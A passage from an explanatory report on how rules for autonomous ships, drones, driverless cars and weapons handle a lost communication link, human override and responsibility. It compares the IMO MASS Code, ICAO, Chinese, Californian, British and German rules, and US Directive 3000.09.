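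That gap matters most for flights that cross borders, because a pilotless aircraft needs special permission from each state it flies over under Article 8 of the convention. Until ICAO finishes its procedures, each state can set its own terms for a lost link, so a drone crossing three countries might need three different routines. Work on security is further along, at least on paper. According to the ITU, ICAO has developed requirements for authentication, protection against replayed messages, and control over who can log on to the link.

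### One master at a time

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its code for autonomous and remotely operated ships, usually called the MASS Code. The code covers cargo ships on international voyages and excludes warships. IMO invited governments to apply it from 1 July 2026. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the full text.

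Every such ship should have a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation "at all times", whatever is steering it. The master may work from a remote operations centre on shore. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. Each new master must have enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over.

If anyone is on board, however, the master must be there too, so a company can't move the captain ashore and leave two engineers on the ship. The Code doesn't directly cover the *Yara Birkeland*, which sails only in Norwegian waters. On an international route, its master couldn't move ashore before the rest of the crew. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the chapter on rescue, under which even an uncrewed ship is expected to be able to shelter people picked up from the sea. Those people would be on board without a master,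 and the Code requires only that they can talk to the centre on shore.

The Code divides authority by function:

- *Route.* The navigation software should not be able to use a voyage plan, or change one, until the master has approved it. This is a consent rule.
- *Collision avoidance.* The software may detect another ship and turn away without asking, as long as it follows the international collision regulations.
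- *Everything under autonomous or remote control.* People must be able to override the navigation system from any place that can control navigation. The override has to be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides.

This division is workable when the master on shore has time to intervene. Two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each take seven and a half minutes to close a gap of three nautical miles, which is long enough for the master to look at the radar picture and object. Close to a pier, the master may have only seconds to do so.

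A company may also divide control differently in different phases of a voyage. Software might navigate in open water and a remote operator near the port, provided the approved description of the ship's operations gives the criteria for switching. This resembles dynamic allocation, but the Code favours human control. Under its chapter on oversight, people should always be able and prepared to take over from the software, but the chapter has no matching provision for software to take over from a person who performs badly.

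Under the IMO text on handovers, two places should never be able to have control at once, the ship and the centre should both show clearly who has it, and the transfer should cause no loss of control. The Two Generals problem shows that no procedure can fully guarantee that both ends will show clearly who has control when the link is failing. A lease can prevent double control, but it leaves a moment with nobody in control. A sensible surveyor would probably accept a one-second gap, since a ship at 12 knots travels about six metres in that time.

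### A ship without its link

Under the Code, the link should be good enough for the voyage and keep its full capacity after any single failure, but the Code sets no figure for latency or availability. Two satellite terminals on one power supply would not meet the single-failure standard if the supply could break. Under the chapter on risk, designers should also consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, because such events defeat most backup links.

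When a ship can no longer stay within the conditions it was approved for, it should enter a *fallback state* that its designers defined and tested beforehand. Losing one system doesn't always require a fallback. A ship whose link has weakened may continue in a "degraded" state if it can still operate safely as a whole. If it leaves its approved conditions without reaching a fallback state, its condition is unsafe under the Code. Brettin and colleagues called the same situation in remote driving an undefined state.

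Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback available at any time. This is wise because an anchor needs shallow water and holding position needs engines. Under other chapters, it should be possible to release the anchor automatically or remotely during a fallback, and the machinery should be able to tolerate a lost connection.

If a storm forms across the approved route while the link is down, the software can't get the master's approval, which it needs to change the voyage plan. It can sail on within the permitted deviation, or enter a fallback state and wait. As with the drone and the storm, the remedy is to approve an alternative route before departure.

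The ship must also be able to alert its remote operators when it has entered a fallback state. This alert won't arrive if the link is dead, so the centre on shore needs its own timer.

There should be an independent way to cut off a centre compromised by an attack. The ship should then either enter a fallback state or accept control from another approved location. Nobody should reconnect the centre until they have checked that it is secure. The cut-off mechanism also needs strong protection, because an intruder who could trigger it falsely would lock out the rightful master.

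All of these provisions use "should" because the Code is voluntary. IMO plans to collect data from ships that use it, then write a binding version and add a chapter to SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. IMO aims for the binding version to enter into force on 1 January 2032, but its road map includes a review of whether the text is mature enough, which could move that date.

### China's standard for driverless cars

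China, by contrast, issued its first legally enforceable safety standard for L3 and L4 autonomous cars in July 2026, according to Yicai's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*. The standard, GB 44721-2026, replaces a voluntary one from 2024 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Global China EV's *LiDAR mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* reported that, under the June draft, models that already have approval get about a year longer.

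Under China's national standard, level 4 vehicles such as robotaxis should manage risks themselves, without relying on remote assistance for the driving task, according to News18a's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving*. Remote staff may still help. An earlier draft allowed assistance in situations the system can't handle, such as collisions, malfunctions and passengers' requests, according to the law firm Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). That draft also required companies to monitor communications with remote staff.

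This is the third view, in which the machine keeps control and the human advises. A lost link should therefore not leave the car unable to drive, because the car was never allowed to depend on the link for driving. Where the car should stop is a separate matter. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide to the country's rules, reports that the industry ministry's benchmark is to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. The stops in Wuhan would be hard to defend by that benchmark if a lost link caused them.

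After the Wuhan incident, China froze new robotaxi licences. The standard governs which vehicles companies may make, import or sell. A taxi service needs separate permission, so the standard doesn't by itself end the freeze.

City rules require much more human supervision. Shanghai's measures for test and demonstration vehicles, which took effect on 30 October 2026, require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default. With approval, one officer may watch up to three. Jiangmen, in southern China, requires at least one officer for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 cars would need about 1,000 people on duty instead of 70.

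A minimum staffing ratio like Shanghai's seems wasteful when few cars need help, but more reasonable in a blackout. Under Shanghai's ratio, Waymo's 829 cars in the San Francisco blackout would have had at least 276 officers. At 30 seconds per answer, those officers could have handled about 550 requests a minute, almost four times as many as 70 agents could. The rule in effect requires spare staff while the software is still unproven. The same ratio would be hard to justify once vehicles have met the national standard.

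Shanghai also requires a driverless vehicle that gets stuck to make a minimal-risk response, and requires its company to send staff within 15 minutes. Under the invented collision rates used earlier, a car standing in a traffic lane has about a 2.5% chance of a crash within 15 minutes and an 18% chance within two hours. The rule is therefore useful, but staff may arrive after the 15 minutes are up, and moving the car out of the lane at once would be safer.

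Chongqing's legislation, in force since 1 November, expressly covers a remote safety officer taking over a vehicle through a cloud platform. This needn't conflict with the national standard, because a car can be built so that a human can drive it remotely but doesn't have to.

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises a draft of the national traffic law, published in August 2026, which has no legal force yet. Under the draft, the manufacturer or importer would deal with any traffic violation committed while the automated driving function was active. If it claimed that the function was unrelated to the violation, it would have to prove that. After a crash, the police could obtain the vehicle's data, and authorities could suspend a system they judged risky. The public could comment on the draft until 26 September.

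### California, Britain and Germany

The driverless testing rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2018 require a communication link between the vehicle and a remote operator. The operator must hold the right driving licence and be able to talk to the passengers. The rules allow but don't require the operator to be able to drive the car or bring it to a minimal risk condition. The car must qualify as level 4 or 5, so it has to handle its own fallback. In 2025 the department proposed separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, two roles that the 2018 definition doesn't clearly separate.

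Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment rather than a person controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car with a remote officer constantly ready to brake would not qualify, even if the officer never touched the controls. The Act makes one company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. On journeys without a responsible person inside, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems.

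Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving comes closest to combining human approval with refusal by the vehicle. It requires a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres. If the only way past a broken-down lorry is across a solid line, the vehicle stops, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre, but the vehicle must reject it if it would endanger people. May Mobility's approvals work much the same way.

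German law requires an autonomous vehicle to put itself into a minimal risk condition if its radio link breaks or an intruder gains access to the link. This is stricter than letting a capable robotaxi continue to its destination, and it may cause needless stops. A separate ordinance, in force since December 2025, allows remote driving for a trial period.

### Weapons that lose contact

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both editions require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They don't require a person to approve every shot, although people often describe the policy that way.

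The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates them.

Under the 2012 text, if communications with an uncrewed platform degrade or fail, a semi-autonomous weapon on board must not by itself select and engage a target that an authorised operator hasn't already selected. If an operator selects two trucks and a jammer then cuts the link, the drone may still attack those trucks, but it may not switch to a third that it finds beside them.

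By this definition, the small drones in Ukraine that guide themselves through the last part of an attack could count as semi-autonomous, provided that a pilot chose the target. The directive's definition also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which work on the same principle. Because the rule restricts the choice of target but lets the weapon steer itself, it would still allow one of the main ways to counter jamming.

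Like any standing permission, an old target selection can become wrong. A truck travelling at 40 km/h covers about 13 km in 20 minutes, and by then it may have reached a village or picked up wounded people. The 2023 edition requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get more input from the operator. If the link is dead, it must end the attack.

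The directive also allows autonomous weapons, usually after senior officials have reviewed the design before development and again before use. Such a weapon doesn't have to stop choosing targets when its link fails, because it was built to choose them. The American policy follows the authorisation view closely for semi-autonomous weapons and much more loosely for autonomous ones, where the human decision may be only to switch the weapon on in a particular place. It is also one country's internal policy, which the department can change without a treaty or a new law.

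### Responsible but not in control

One objection to these rules is that naming a responsible human doesn't give that human any more control. A person can then take the blame for a system they could barely influence. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The ship's master is the best test, because the IMO text is written to prevent this outcome. It calls for a means to intervene, ample time, and enough information to understand the situation. But it doesn't limit a master to one ship. A centre that runs several ships needs a staffing document for each and a plan for dividing the watches. Adding a ship may require the authorities to review the approval.

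Suppose each ship needs the master's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. Suppose also that the link works 99.5% of the time and that a master who is free responds correctly and in time in 90% of cases. When a ship needs help, the chance that the master can change the outcome is the product of the chances that the link is up, that no other ship is already occupying the master, and that the master responds correctly and in time.

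| Ships per master | Chance that the master is free | Chance of effective control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 95% | 85% |
| 6 | 77% | 69% |
| 10 | 63% | 56% |

In every row the master is fully responsible for the ship. A perfect link would add less than half a percentage point in each case, whereas cutting the number of ships from ten to two adds 29 points. Real figures would probably be worse for large groups, since one storm can cause trouble for several ships at once.

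The objection therefore holds against a rule that merely requires somebody to be responsible, but only partly against the Code, which gives authorities grounds to refuse a centre where one master has too many ships. Authorities may not use those grounds while the Code is voluntary and contains no numbers.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the link is lost. The master stays responsible "at all times", including hours when no command can reach the ship. It seems fair to hold the master to account for earlier choices, such as sailing into an area with poor coverage or approving a route with no alternative, but unfair to do so when the ship runs aground because of a fallback state that a designer created and a government approved. The same applies to a remote pilot whose aircraft hits another while following its lost-link route.

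| Rule | Who answers | What that party may not control |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Remote pilot in command | The aircraft after the link fails |
| MASS Code | Master | A fallback that others designed, and several ships calling at once |
| China's draft traffic law | Manufacturer or importer | Remote staff who work for another company |
| UK Act | Authorised company and licensed operator | Each other's mistakes |
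| Directive 3000.09 | Commander and operator | What happens at the target after the last contact |

Road regulators avoid some of this difficulty by making companies responsible. A company can rewrite the software, hire more agents or withdraw a fleet, which no single agent can do. The NTSB likewise addressed most of its Nogales recommendations to the agency that ran the flights, even though the pilot had skipped the checklist.

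But shared duties also leave gaps. Under China's draft, the manufacturer would have to deal with the violation in a case like the school bus in Austin. If a separate taxi company employed the agent who wrongly answered "No", the manufacturer might argue that its driving function had worked as designed, and a court would have to decide whether following bad advice is part of driving. For weapons, making a company or a ministry pay is not enough, because courts can punish individuals under the law of war and must establish what each of them knew and chose.

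Records help show whether a responsible person had control. Under the Code, ships should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct both the remote operation and the software's decisions. China has required automated-driving recorders since January 2026, and in September its Supreme People's Court told judges they may order companies to hand over the data when it is needed to determine the cause of a crash. An investigator with such a log can check when the alert reached the operator, what was on the screen, how many other vehicles were calling, and how many seconds the operator had left to send a command that could still work.
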